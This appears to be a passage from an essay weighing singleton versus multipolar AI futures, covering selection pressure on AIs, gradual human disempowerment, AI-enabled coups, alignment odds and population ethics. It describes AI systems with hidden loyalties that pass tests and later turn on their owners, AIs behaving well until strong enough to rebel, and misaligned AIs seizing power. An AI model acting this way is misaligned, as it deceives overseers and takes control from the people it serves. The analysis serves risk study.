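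People can enjoy music and holidays today partly because they reproduce slowly and often want few children. Bostrom notes that someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm or egg banks, which few people do. An upload could copy itself instantly, and its copy would be an adult. Suppose an upload earns 100 units and needs 95 to pay for its computer, so it can spend 5 on music. If uploads with no interest in music keep copying themselves until wages fall to 95, the music lover must give up music or stop running.

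Humour and dancing might survive if they helped minds to advertise their abilities, as a peacock's tail advertises the bird's health. But Bostrom suspects that advanced minds could hire auditors to inspect them directly, which would use fewer resources. Consciousness may be harder to eliminate. If any intelligent system that models itself is conscious, then even a world of expanders would contain conscious minds, because expanders would need such systems to design ships and fight intelligent enemies. Nobody knows whether all such systems are conscious, or whether those minds would be glad to exist.

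Bostrom offers the two scenarios as a challenge to the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far, not as predictions. Even if life nearly always died out early, every observer would see a past in which life had survived, so that past is weak evidence about what comes next.

Natural selection could also act on AIs without anyone copying a human mind. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs seem to meet all three, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works best. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, an AI told "don't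 get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it could be more profitable, and other companies may copy it.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, shows what would be needed to resist this. Let z be a trait, w the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ the average number of copies. The average of z changes in one generation by

Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

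The covariance term measures the effect of some individuals leaving more copies than others. The other term measures the effect of differences between copies and their originals. Suppose half of all AIs are unscrupulous, and companies make 1.1 copies of each unscrupulous AI for every copy of an honest one. If unscrupulous AIs have a z of 1 and honest ones a z of 0, the covariance is 0.025 and w̄ is 1.05. The unscrupulous share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation and is above 99% after 50 generations.

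If engineers inspect every new copy and make more than one in eleven of the unscrupulous ones honest, the unscrupulous AIs die out, because 1.1 × 10/11 is exactly 1. Governments could also fine companies enough for using unscrupulous AIs that those AIs were no longer worth copying. Selection doesn't have to favour selfishness while people control what gets copied, as dog breeders have shown. Hendrycks worries that people will give up that control. A company whose AI has gone a year without a mistake will be tempted to stop checking it, and later the AIs may design their own successors.

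### Losing power without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control of civilisation even if no AI tried to seize it. Today's economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American GDP, and workers have received around 60% of GDP for more than a century. A government that starved its population would soon lose its tax revenue and its soldiers.

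If machines did the work, these pressures would weaken together. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, and the companies could spend part of their profits persuading the state and the public to remove the remaining limits. Firms that kept humans in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected machines to take, which would make the machines harder to do without.

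Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they can't afford necessities. Rising prices for scarce goods could turn the relative case into the absolute one. Suppose humans start with all the world's income, their income grows by 1% a year, and the whole economy grows by 10%. After 50 years, their income has risen by 64% but is only 1.4% of the total. They could buy more manufactured goods than ever if prices stayed the same. But if the price of land rose with the economy, they could afford only about 1.4% as much land as before, and farmers would have to outbid buyers who wanted the land for data centres and solar panels.

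*Gradual Disempowerment* offers no concrete plan for stopping this, and its authors think nobody else has one. Aligning each AI with its designer would not be enough, since every company could have an obedient AI and still lay off its workers. The argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about how far it would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, because workers who lose their jobs in a democracy could still vote to tax the machines or shut them down while they had the power to do so.

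### Limits on competition

Bostrom considers two ways to stop competition from eliminating what people value. The first is to prevent every dangerous kind of mind from appearing. This would probably mean banning experiments and self-improvement, and even then, some people alive today would already be willing to copy themselves endlessly. He prefers the second, which is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax minds that outsource their thinking and subsidise those that live fuller lives, while still allowing outsourcing where it was most useful.

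Bostrom thinks only a singleton could keep up such a policy. If the policy reduced one country's growth from 10% to 9% a year, a rival without it would be about 2.5 times as large after a century and 96 times as large after five. But the calculation about starships suggests that the policy would be much less of a disadvantage once growth depends on settling new territory. A power that had secured its territory, and could defend it, might be able to keep up a humane policy indefinitely without ruling everyone else. Bostrom's conclusion is strongest for the earlier period of rapid growth.

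Rules against expanders would have to go further than a tax and prevent people from building them. They might also have to limit how fast anyone could copy themselves, acquire weapons or settle space. Inspectors enforcing a ban on dangerous values would have to examine minds and decide which values were dangerous. Established powers could use the same authority against newcomers who threatened their position, as guilds once kept out cheaper craftsmen. A government might also suppress harmful competition so thoroughly that nobody discovered anything, or fail to notice that its own departments had begun to compete in the same way. And if alien expanders existed, a civilisation that had restrained itself would be less ready to meet them.

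Tolerating expanders might be safer if defenders have the advantage in space. If there is an 80% chance that defenders have this advantage, and expanders would ruin everything otherwise, tolerating them would reduce the future's expected value by about a fifth. This estimate is too optimistic about unsettled space, because even a perfect defence protects only what someone already holds. It also assumes that no small group could destroy everything at once, for example by triggering a collapse of space into a more stable state.

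### Could competition produce decent values?

In a December 2025 talk, Millidge gave the best reason to think that competition might not destroy what people value, which is that human values came from fierce competition. People who cooperate can defeat people who don't, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Societies later turned these feelings into ideas such as justice and honour. Competition can also leave diversity intact, as it has among plankton, which remain extremely diverse even though they compete for the same sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean.

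He lists conditions under which competition tends to produce cooperative values and asks whether AIs would meet them. The table's last column applies the same conditions to dealings between AIs and humans.

| Condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Met if no AI is stronger than the rest combined | Not met |
| Gains from cooperation | Probably large, unless each AI cares about a single narrow goal | Small once machines can do all the work |
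| Ways to catch cheats | Perhaps excellent, because AIs could read each other's code | Poor, because humans might not understand what the AIs were doing |
| Memory and reputation | Probably better than among people | Other AIs would remember a betrayal but might not mind it |
| Good communication | Very fast | Very slow by machine standards |
| Too little computing power to calculate every case | Uncertain | An AI might often be able to tell when cheating was safe |

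The condition about computing power comes from Millidge's view that rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts. Stealing usually leads to retaliation, and people who can't predict exactly when they would escape it are better off never stealing. An AI that could work out each case might cooperate almost all the time and still have no value that would stop it from stealing from a victim who couldn't retaliate. Perfect monitoring could have a similar effect, since AIs that could never deceive one another would not need a sense of honour.

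Commenters under the transcript raised a more basic objection, that AIs might develop trust and friendship among themselves and leave humans out. One compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be dead. Another argued that evolution could have solved cooperation with instincts quite unlike ours, just as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's. Millidge's argument therefore gives more hope for civilisation among machines than for humans.

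Millidge's suggestions for humans depend on what people build at the start. If most AIs cared about humans, even in somewhat different ways, they could work together against the few that didn't. He also hopes that people will connect their brains to machines and take part in the AIs' society. That might solve the problem of slow communication, but a biological brain would still be a small part of any combined mind and use a lot of resources, so competitors might do better without one.

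### Property rights for people with nothing to sell

Humans might not need AIs to care about them if AIs respected property. Hanson compares humans to people choosing a country to retire to. They don't expect to do useful work there, so they look for a country that obeys its own laws. If AIs relied on the same courts to protect their own contracts, they would have reason to worry when anyone robbed a human.

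If the law holds, humans could become much richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose humans own 10% of the world's wealth, all wealth earns 10% a year, and AIs reinvest everything while humans spend a tenth of their income. After a century, the human share falls to about 4%, but humans are about 5,500 times as rich as at the start. Bostrom accepts that strict enforcement might let minds with human interests survive on what they already own. He would still count the outcome as a disaster because their competitors would take nearly all unclaimed resources, though people who care mainly about living well on Earth might disagree.

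It is much less certain that the law would hold. AIs could protect one another's property without protecting humans', because humans are easy to tell apart from AIs. In *Johnson v. McIntosh* (1823), the United States Supreme Court held that Native Americans had only a right to occupy their land and could not sell full title to private buyers. Settlers went on trusting each other's deeds. Individual ownership did not secure Native Americans' land either. In 1887 Congress began to divide tribal land into private plots, and by 1934 the land in Native American hands had fallen from about 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold much of the lost land as "surplus", and owners lost other land through taxes, debt and fraud.

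A superintelligence would have even better ways to take property legally. It could lobby for a tax that only humans had to pay, or persuade people to sign bad contracts. Humans would need AI trustees to protect them, and those trustees would themselves have to be aligned. Bostrom adds that even well-protected owners might spend too little on preserving humane ways of life, because each may leave the cost to others who also want them to survive.

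Pensioners keep their property in most countries, although many have little labour to sell. Workers have reasons to protect them, since they expect to grow old, often love their parents and have to face pensioners at elections. An AI will never become human, and it may not love humans or need their votes. If humans have nothing to trade, a law that protects them will last only if some of the powers that enforce it care about humans, fear the precedent that breaking it would set, or can't break their word.

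An unbreakable commitment would be the most reliable of these if anyone could make one. Bostrom imagines a war in which advanced minds can bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Rival coalitions bid for support before they know who will win, so some members with humane values get good terms, and the victors cannot abandon them afterwards. Humans could try for a similar bargain while AIs still depended on human workers, but they would have to check that the AIs were bound by it, and nobody can do that with today's systems.

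## How much worse is one bad ruler than many?

In a world of many powers, a human whose AI trustee broke its promises might find a more honest one under another power. Under a single power, that person would have no alternative, and bad government would affect everyone.

### What corrects a failing state

Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't, but he also lists its disadvantages. A bad singleton would be free of the checks and remedies that other states provide today. A state that ruins its economy now may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach those who stay, and a more successful country may give reformers an example to copy.

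History has examples of most of these. In 1979 Vietnam's army overthrew the Khmer Rouge, who had killed more than a million Cambodians. About 2.7 million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin visited a supermarket in Texas, and an aide later said that this destroyed his remaining faith in Soviet communism. But outside correction is unreliable. Vietnam invaded largely because the Khmer Rouge had attacked across its border, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, even though neighboring South Korea became much richer.

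The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* objects mainly that people harmed by a world government could not emigrate, or "vote with their feet". It also argues that voters, who already know too little about national policy, would do worse in a world state.

The main difference between a single power and many is how long a tyranny lasts once it begins. Ruling more people doesn't by itself make a single power worse. If each of a hundred equal states has a 10% chance of being a tyranny, a tenth of humanity lives under tyranny on average, and a world state with the same 10% chance has the same average.

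Suppose decent government lasts 200 years on average and tyranny lasts 50. States then spend 50 years in every 250, or 20% of the time, under tyranny. If a world state's decent periods also averaged 200 years but its tyrannies lasted 5,000, it would spend 96% of the time under tyranny. If its decent periods lasted ten times as long, the figure would still be 71%. To get back to 20%, its decent periods would have to average 20,000 years.

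### A misaligned machine

A single power could go bad because its AI is misaligned, because a few people use an obedient AI to seize control, or because a ruler who means well has mistaken values. Rivals help in a different way in each case.

Even an AI that cares nothing for humans might treat them better if it had rivals. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. It starts with a case where humans can punish the AI, then removes their advantages one at a time. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with other AIs for what humans produce. In the third, the AI has no rivals, and in the bleakest case it also has no long-term stake in humanity.

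A simple calculation shows how much people could gain from competition between rulers. Suppose a ruler takes a share t of what people produce, and output falls as t rises, so that it equals 1 − t. The ruler collects t(1 − t), which is largest when t is one half. Output is then 0.5 and people keep 0.25. If a neighbouring ruler takes only 20% and people are free to move, the local ruler can't take much more than that. At 20%, output is 0.8 and people keep 0.64.

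This protection would end once machines could do all the work, because no ruler would then gain by attracting people.

### A coup with obedient machines

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that solving alignment would not remove the danger. A machine able to dominate humanity will probably do so if its goals are unlike ours. If it faithfully serves people instead, the few who control it may have far more power than any existing technology could give them.

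Coups have usually needed many accomplices. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make accomplices unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every test and later turned on the government that had bought them. A few insiders could keep the most capable system to themselves and use it to design weapons, break into computers and plan how to take power.

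They recommend that companies check their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy from several independent suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, plotters inside one company would control only a third of the robots.

A leader who already commands the state might not need a dramatic coup. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a series of steps ambiguous enough that most people who might resist would find it safer to do nothing. By the time the aim was obvious, it might be too late to resist. The post also warns against taking much comfort from the record of stable democracies, because there are few independent cases and people can choose whether to count ones like Chile, which was a stable democracy until 1973.

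Having many powers limits the damage from a coup only if the plotters can't conquer their neighbours. Suppose each government has a 1% chance of falling to a coup in a century. With twenty independent governments, the chance that at least one falls is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰), although the other nineteen usually survive. But if the winners of any coup could take over the whole world, twenty governments would give plotters twenty chances to do so, and one well-guarded government would be safer.

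Giving one country a monopoly on superintelligence would not remove the risk of dictatorship either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to reach superintelligence first, partly because he feared permanent totalitarian rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this fear reasonable but argues that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America. It adds that he seemed to assume China would not start a war to prevent the monopoly.

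A failed or partly successful coup might also end with an AI in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use humans to control those systems while doing so. A misaligned system would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power it had seized. Because a human coup could thus become an AI takeover, the probabilities of the two can't simply be added.

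### A ruler who means well

John Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) was humane for its time, but it opposed tolerating atheists on the grounds that they could not be trusted to keep their promises. If a kind and competent ruler had taken over the world in 1689 and made Locke's views permanent, atheists would still be outlaws. People today presumably hold views that will look equally bad in three centuries, and they don't know which ones.

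Some mistakes would matter much more than others. Suppose a ruler divides 100 units of resources between comfort, x, and freedom, y, and that people value the result at √(xy). The best division is 50 each, which produces a world worth 50. A ruler who slightly overrates comfort and chooses 60 and 40 produces a world worth about 49, a loss of only 2%. One who chooses 90 and 10 produces a world worth 30. A ruler who ignores freedom altogether, even with good intentions, spends everything on comfort and produces a world worth zero.

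A weak government with this blind spot would do less harm, because people would find freedom in the places it couldn't reach. A superintelligence would pursue its mistaken goal much more thoroughly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies a mathematical model in which an AI optimises a substitute for what people value after passing tests meant to keep the two close. In the model, catastrophe remains possible for a wide class of tests, even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees. The result doesn't establish how likely catastrophe is, because the model includes no assumption about which substitute goals training tends to produce.

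Several well-meaning rulers would also make mistakes, but probably not all the same ones. If one ruler's people lived comfortably without freedom, they and their ruler could see another country where people had both comfort and freedom. A single ruler would have to imagine such a country. An outside example helps most when the ruler means well, because that ruler is willing to learn from it.

### How past tyrannies ended

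In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asks whether the most oppressive governments of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or by luck. He calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature and controls the economy, the press and the police for that purpose. Such regimes killed over 100 million civilians.

Foreign armies ended Nazi rule. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because Stalin and Mao died and their successors were less willing to sacrifice lives. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. By 1985 the Soviet leadership had trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years and chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. Misery alone did not bring these regimes down. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

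Caplan thinks the free world did much to produce these reformers. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders loyal by cutting off contact, as communist Albania did, but it would miss foreign inventions and might fall so far behind that its neighbours could remove it at little risk. A world regime would not face this trade-off, because it would have no neighbours to fall behind.

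AI could remove the other weaknesses. A ruler whose goals survive in an exact copy has no succession problem. Caplan doubts that more cameras would have made past tyrannies last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to frighten everyone else. The main threat came from officials who had secretly stopped believing. He imagines that future regimes might find them with brain scans, but a ruler who staffed the government with loyal AIs would have no such officials.

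A dictator with honest AI advisers might also make fewer mistakes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and Caplan blames this kind of error partly on subordinates who are afraid to deliver bad news. Better advice might spare people some suffering, but it would also keep the regime in power. And a mistake can only bring a ruler down if somebody is able to exploit it, as the United States was when Hitler ensured his defeat by declaring war on it.

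Having many powers would not help if they were all tyrannies, because people are protected by the survival of at least one power that is different from the rest. In George Orwell's *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world, and an official who visited either of the others would find the same poverty. Caplan thinks this arrangement would be more stable than the twentieth century's but less stable than a single world state, because one of the three might split and a new country might liberalise.

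A would-be world dictator would have a harder job in one respect, because there would be no foreign enemy to rally subjects against. Orwell's three states need each other as enemies to keep up their subjects' fervour. Two readers argued about world government under an early extract from Caplan's chapter on Econlib (2005). James wrote that politicians readily ignore constitutions even now, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere to go. Herb Kahler answered that dictators justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign threat, and a world federation would have none. But the lack of an enemy would matter less to a ruler with robot police, who would have less need for anyone's fervour.

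In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might make a totalitarian one less likely than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would start out democratic, so the danger was what it might turn into later. He thought it highly implausible that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue the rest. That claim is easier to defend for a slow race than for one in which AIs improve themselves. Caplan also worried that fear of other catastrophes would persuade people to unite, so arguments for a single power based on pandemics or easily made nuclear bombs could help produce a tyranny.

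In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand more, and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at "much less than 1%". According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the obstacles are that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

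A singleton has already overcome the biggest of those obstacles. If someone thinks that lasting totalitarianism has a 1% chance overall, that it can only arise under a singleton, and that a singleton has a 10% chance of forming, then they must also think that a singleton, once formed, has a 10% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. So people who give low overall estimates can still have good reason to worry about creating a singleton. All of these estimates are guesses, because the collapse of the Soviet bloc was, as Caplan says, really only one observation.

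### One gamble or twenty

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a statistical argument that humanity is more likely to survive under many powers than under one. Suppose every new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and those can speak up for humans.

If each of twenty independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But one may not be enough. The chance of at least three is 32%, of at least four 13%, and of at least five only 4%. Twenty AIs are therefore a better gamble than one only if humans need no more than four of them to be aligned.

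The number of friendly AIs humans need depends on what the unfriendly ones want and can do. If the unfriendly AIs are mostly indifferent, one friendly AI may be enough, provided it can defend a small territory or trade its share of the Solar System for the Earth's safety. If the unfriendly AIs would combine to take everything, humans might need ten or more friendly ones. If any one unfriendly AI could release an unstoppable plague, all twenty AIs would have to be aligned, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

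Adding more AIs doesn't solve this. If each of a thousand independent AIs has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, the aligned share will almost certainly be between 7% and 13%. Instead of a one-in-ten chance of a friendly ruler, humanity would be nearly certain to have about a tenth of the AIs on its side. That is far better if a tenth is enough to protect people, and far worse if it isn't. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might have influence in a coalition, as small states sometimes do. But small states usually have something their allies want, and humans may not.

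The calculation also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Companies copy one another's training methods, hire one another's researchers and run thousands of copies of a single model. If all twenty AIs were built with the same method, any hidden flaw in it could affect them all. They would succeed or fail together, and the chance would be back at 10%. In an intermediate case, four independent methods would each be used to build five of the AIs.

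| Aligned AIs needed | Twenty independent AIs | Four methods, five AIs each | One shared method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 34% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.0007% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁸% | 0.01% | 10% |

If every company uses the same method to make its AI friendly, the AIs are likely to succeed or fail together. Someone who believes that a few hostile AIs could destroy everything should want this, provided the method is the best available, because shared success is the only realistic way to get twenty friendly AIs. But someone who believes that a few friendly AIs could protect humanity should want the methods to differ, so that a flaw in one method doesn't make every AI hostile.

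Using varied designs may make each AI less likely to be friendly, because, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note, very different AIs would be harder to align with any one strategy. If making all twenty AIs different lowered each one's chance of being friendly from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one friendly AI would fall from 88% to 64%. The chance of at least three would fall from 32% to about 8%, which is lower than the original 10% chance for a single AI.

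The comparison also depends on how likely each AI is to be aligned, which nobody knows. If the chance were 90%, a single ruler would be friendly 90% of the time. With twenty independent AIs, at least fifteen would be friendly 99% of the time, but all twenty would be friendly only 12% of the time. Better alignment thus strengthens the case for many powers if friendly AIs can contain the rest, but weakens it if they can't.

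### Bystanders and second attempts

Even friendly AIs could get people killed by fighting one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity might end up as a "civilian casualty", and that if conflict is likely enough to persist, a single gamble on one ruler could be safer. Suppose one friendly AI is enough to keep humans safe, so that a world of many powers begins with an 88% chance of being safe for humans, but each year there is a one-in-a-thousand risk of a war that kills everyone. After about 2,200 years, the chance that humans are still alive and safe has fallen to 10%, the same as under a single ruler who never changes. If the yearly risk is one in ten thousand, the fall to 10% takes about 22,000 years.

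A single ruler's 10% would also fall if the ruler could go bad later, and the risk of war might fall as the powers settled farther apart. The comparison therefore depends on whether the dangerous period is short. If many powers could get through a few risky centuries and then settle distant regions, they might keep most of their initial advantage.

The strongest practical reason to prefer many powers over one is that people can learn from a failure they survive. Where no AI can take over, builders can examine a misaligned one and do better with the next. Nearly everything engineers know about aligning today's language models came from working with earlier models. If researchers in 2015 had needed to design a complete method for aligning such a model without ever having seen one, they would almost certainly have failed.

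Suppose the first AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and builders learn enough from each failure to raise the next AI's chance by ten percentage points. The chance that at least one of the first five is aligned is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 85%, compared with 41% if they learn nothing. More importantly, if all five fail, the sixth has a 60% chance. A world that gives the first AI supreme power gets no later attempts.

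This works only if people can see the failures and survive them. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to rebel, people would have no earlier failures to learn from. A defence that contains one rogue AI might also fail against five that share the same hidden goal.

### Can a single power keep its critics?

Bostrom replies to his own objection, in a parenthesis, that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within its borders. One region could try an economic policy that the others thought foolish, people could move wherever life was better, and the singleton could copy whatever worked. Emigration, imported ideas and the example of other societies would survive on a smaller scale. The singleton could also hold elections and protect a hostile press.

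A world ruled by a singleton, a power that can prevent threats to its own supremacy, could still remove a bad leader if the supreme power were a constitution rather than a person. Voters in a world republic, for example, could dismiss every minister without threatening the republic. But they would have no help if the whole order went bad, for instance because somebody else controlled the machines that counted the votes.

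However, internal variety doesn't replace an independent army, and the centre could withdraw that variety. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, China promised that Hong Kong's way of life would remain unchanged for fifty years after 1997. In 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that ended most open opposition there. More than 100,000 people then moved to Britain, which they could do because Britain was a separate country.

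Internal correction that depends on the ruler's goodwill is most reliable under a well-meaning ruler, who needs it least. Such a ruler would have a reason to keep its critics, to help it find its own mistakes. It could even build the chance of being wrong into its goal and refuse to make any contested value permanent. But a misaligned machine would regard critics as an obstacle, and plotters who had just seized power would close the newspapers first.

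The other kinds of ruler can be bound only if somebody else is able to refuse them. The founders might give three separately built AIs control over the weapons and the rules, and require all three to agree before anyone could abolish a region's autonomy or cancel an election. If each AI had a 10% chance of being corrupt, and the chances were independent, all three would be corrupt only once in a thousand cases. If a shared training method made them either all corrupt or all honest, the chance would again be one in ten. Requiring agreement would also slow reform. If each honest AI independently rejected 10% of good changes by mistake, the three together would block about 27% of them, making it harder for people to undo a mistake like Locke's once they had entrenched it.

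## How does the best choice depend on what one values?

Two people could agree on every relevant probability, including how likely each AI is to be corrupt, and still prefer different futures. Suppose both believe that a singleton has a 30% chance of being good. If it is good, it devotes all the resources within reach to good ends; if it is bad, the future is worth nothing. They also believe that a multipolar world has a 90% chance of avoiding ruin, but that its powers would spend only a tenth of their resources on good ends.

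One of them thinks value grows in proportion to resources, so that twice as many flourishing planets are twice as good. She scores the singleton at 0.3 × 1, or 0.30, and the multipolar world at 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The other holds a satiable view and thinks a tenth of the resources is enough for everything that matters, so he scores the singleton at 0.30 and the multipolar world at 0.90.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines such scores by setting extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill both work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

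### Where the answer changes

The table shows where the singleton and the multipolar world would tie if one input changed and the others stayed the same. It assumes that, on the satiable scale, value falls in proportion to the share of resources going to good ends once that share is below a tenth.

| Input | Original figure | Tie on the proportional scale | Tie on the satiable scale |
|---|---|---|---|
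| Chance that the singleton is good | 30% | 9% | 90% |
| Share that the many powers spend on good ends | 10% | 33% | 3.3% |
| Chance that the multipolar world avoids ruin | 90% | Never, since even certainty scores only 0.10 | 30% |

People can also hold views between these two. Someone who thought 30% of the resources was enough would be indifferent, because the multipolar world would then provide a third of what was needed. Someone who valued resources by their square root and scored the multipolar world at 0.28 would be almost indifferent.

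The singleton's lead on the proportional scale comes from assuming that it has a 30% chance of being good, while only a tenth of the multipolar world's resources go to good ends. If a tenth of the powers were good and a randomly chosen power became the singleton, it would have a 10% chance of being good. The singleton would then score 0.10 and the multipolar world 0.09. Someone who values resources proportionally therefore has little reason to accept Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument that many AIs are a better gamble than one, unless having many powers brings some further benefit.

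### Comfortable, managed and confined to one star

Suppose a superintelligence keeps humans in permanent comfort in the Solar System and uses everything else for ends of no value. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, humans have one star in 2 × 10²¹, and this future scores about 5 × 10⁻²² on the proportional scale. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a perfect singleton would score higher. Almost the whole score depends on what the superintelligence does with the other stars. If it filled them with flourishing digital minds, the future could be close to ideal even though humans had no say in it.

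On a satiable scale, the same future could score very well. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. For illustration, they score it at 0.8 on two satiable views and at 0.0001 on a proportional one. Managed humans would have the comfort but not self-government, so 0.8 is probably too high for their future. If losing self-government halved the value, a guarantee of managed comfort would score 0.4, better than the singleton's 0.30 but much worse than the multipolar world's 0.90.

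A future with a tiny score on the proportional scale need not be bleak to live in. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against picturing these futures as barren or hollow. Our own world, with all its pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) similarly reject the assumption that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly the best possible.

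### Which moral views fit which scale?

Total utilitarians judge a population by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They use the proportional scale, because more stars can support more good lives.

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy, but are neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees will care mainly about people already alive, and little about whether distant galaxies are put to good use, because eight billion people need very little of the universe. If a bad singleton or a ruined multipolar world would kill everyone, the expected number of survivors is 2.4 billion under the singleton and 7.2 billion under many powers.

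Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. A tenth of the reachable universe is more than enough for everyone, but if a few owners kept all of it and billions of people went hungry, the multipolar world would fail by Frankfurt's standard.

Rights are harder to put on either scale. Seizing the world wrongs the people who lose their say, even if the ruler turns out to be kind. Someone who gives rights priority might refuse the singleton's gamble at any odds, but accept a singleton that people had freely agreed to create. They would also object to managed life, however comfortable, for the reasons Pettit's account of freedom suggests.

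Moorhouse and MacAskill think plausible moral views are rarely as easy to satisfy as these examples suggest. Someone could believe that the goodness of the universe as a whole has an upper limit. But the universe probably contains so much life elsewhere that humanity could change the total only slightly, and even a curve that levels off is nearly straight over such a small range. People with this view should therefore value humanity's resources almost in proportion to their quantity.

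One could instead apply the limit to the difference humanity makes. The results then depend on whether good and bad things cancel out before the limit applies. If they don't, and suffering counts as much as happiness, a single star system of suffering could do as much harm as the common-sense utopia does good, even in a civilisation that filled every other reachable star system with happy people. If they do cancel out, a good future is easy to reach, but a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find both results odd.

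Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey gives good reason to doubt that capping total value is enough to make a scale satiable. It is a weaker reply to people who care about rights or about those now alive, since they may not think morality is about the total value of the universe at all. The survey covers only views that can rank every pair of uncertain prospects. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival over making a good future better.

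Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a different kind of limit, in which near-copies of an experience add less and less value. Most accounts of population ethics imply that the best use of the universe is to find the most valuable experience that resources can produce and copy it everywhere. MacAskill adds the limit because he thinks a varied world would be better.

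Variety matters more if each type of experience adds less value as it receives more resources. Suppose a type that receives x units of resources contributes x/(x + 10) to total value. Spending 100 units on one type yields 0.91, while dividing them equally among four very different types yields 2.86. Many powers with different tastes might produce this variety without planning to. A singleton could also produce it, but only if it valued variety or left people free to create it.

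### How narrow is the target?

The example counts all "good ends" as equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a rich, peaceful society might miss most of what it could achieve and never notice. For example, it might own digital minds as we own software, or give them the vote and be outnumbered by them. It might fill space with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship also matter, or spend its resources on those other goods when only bliss does. Some environmentalists would count settling other stars as a catastrophe in itself.

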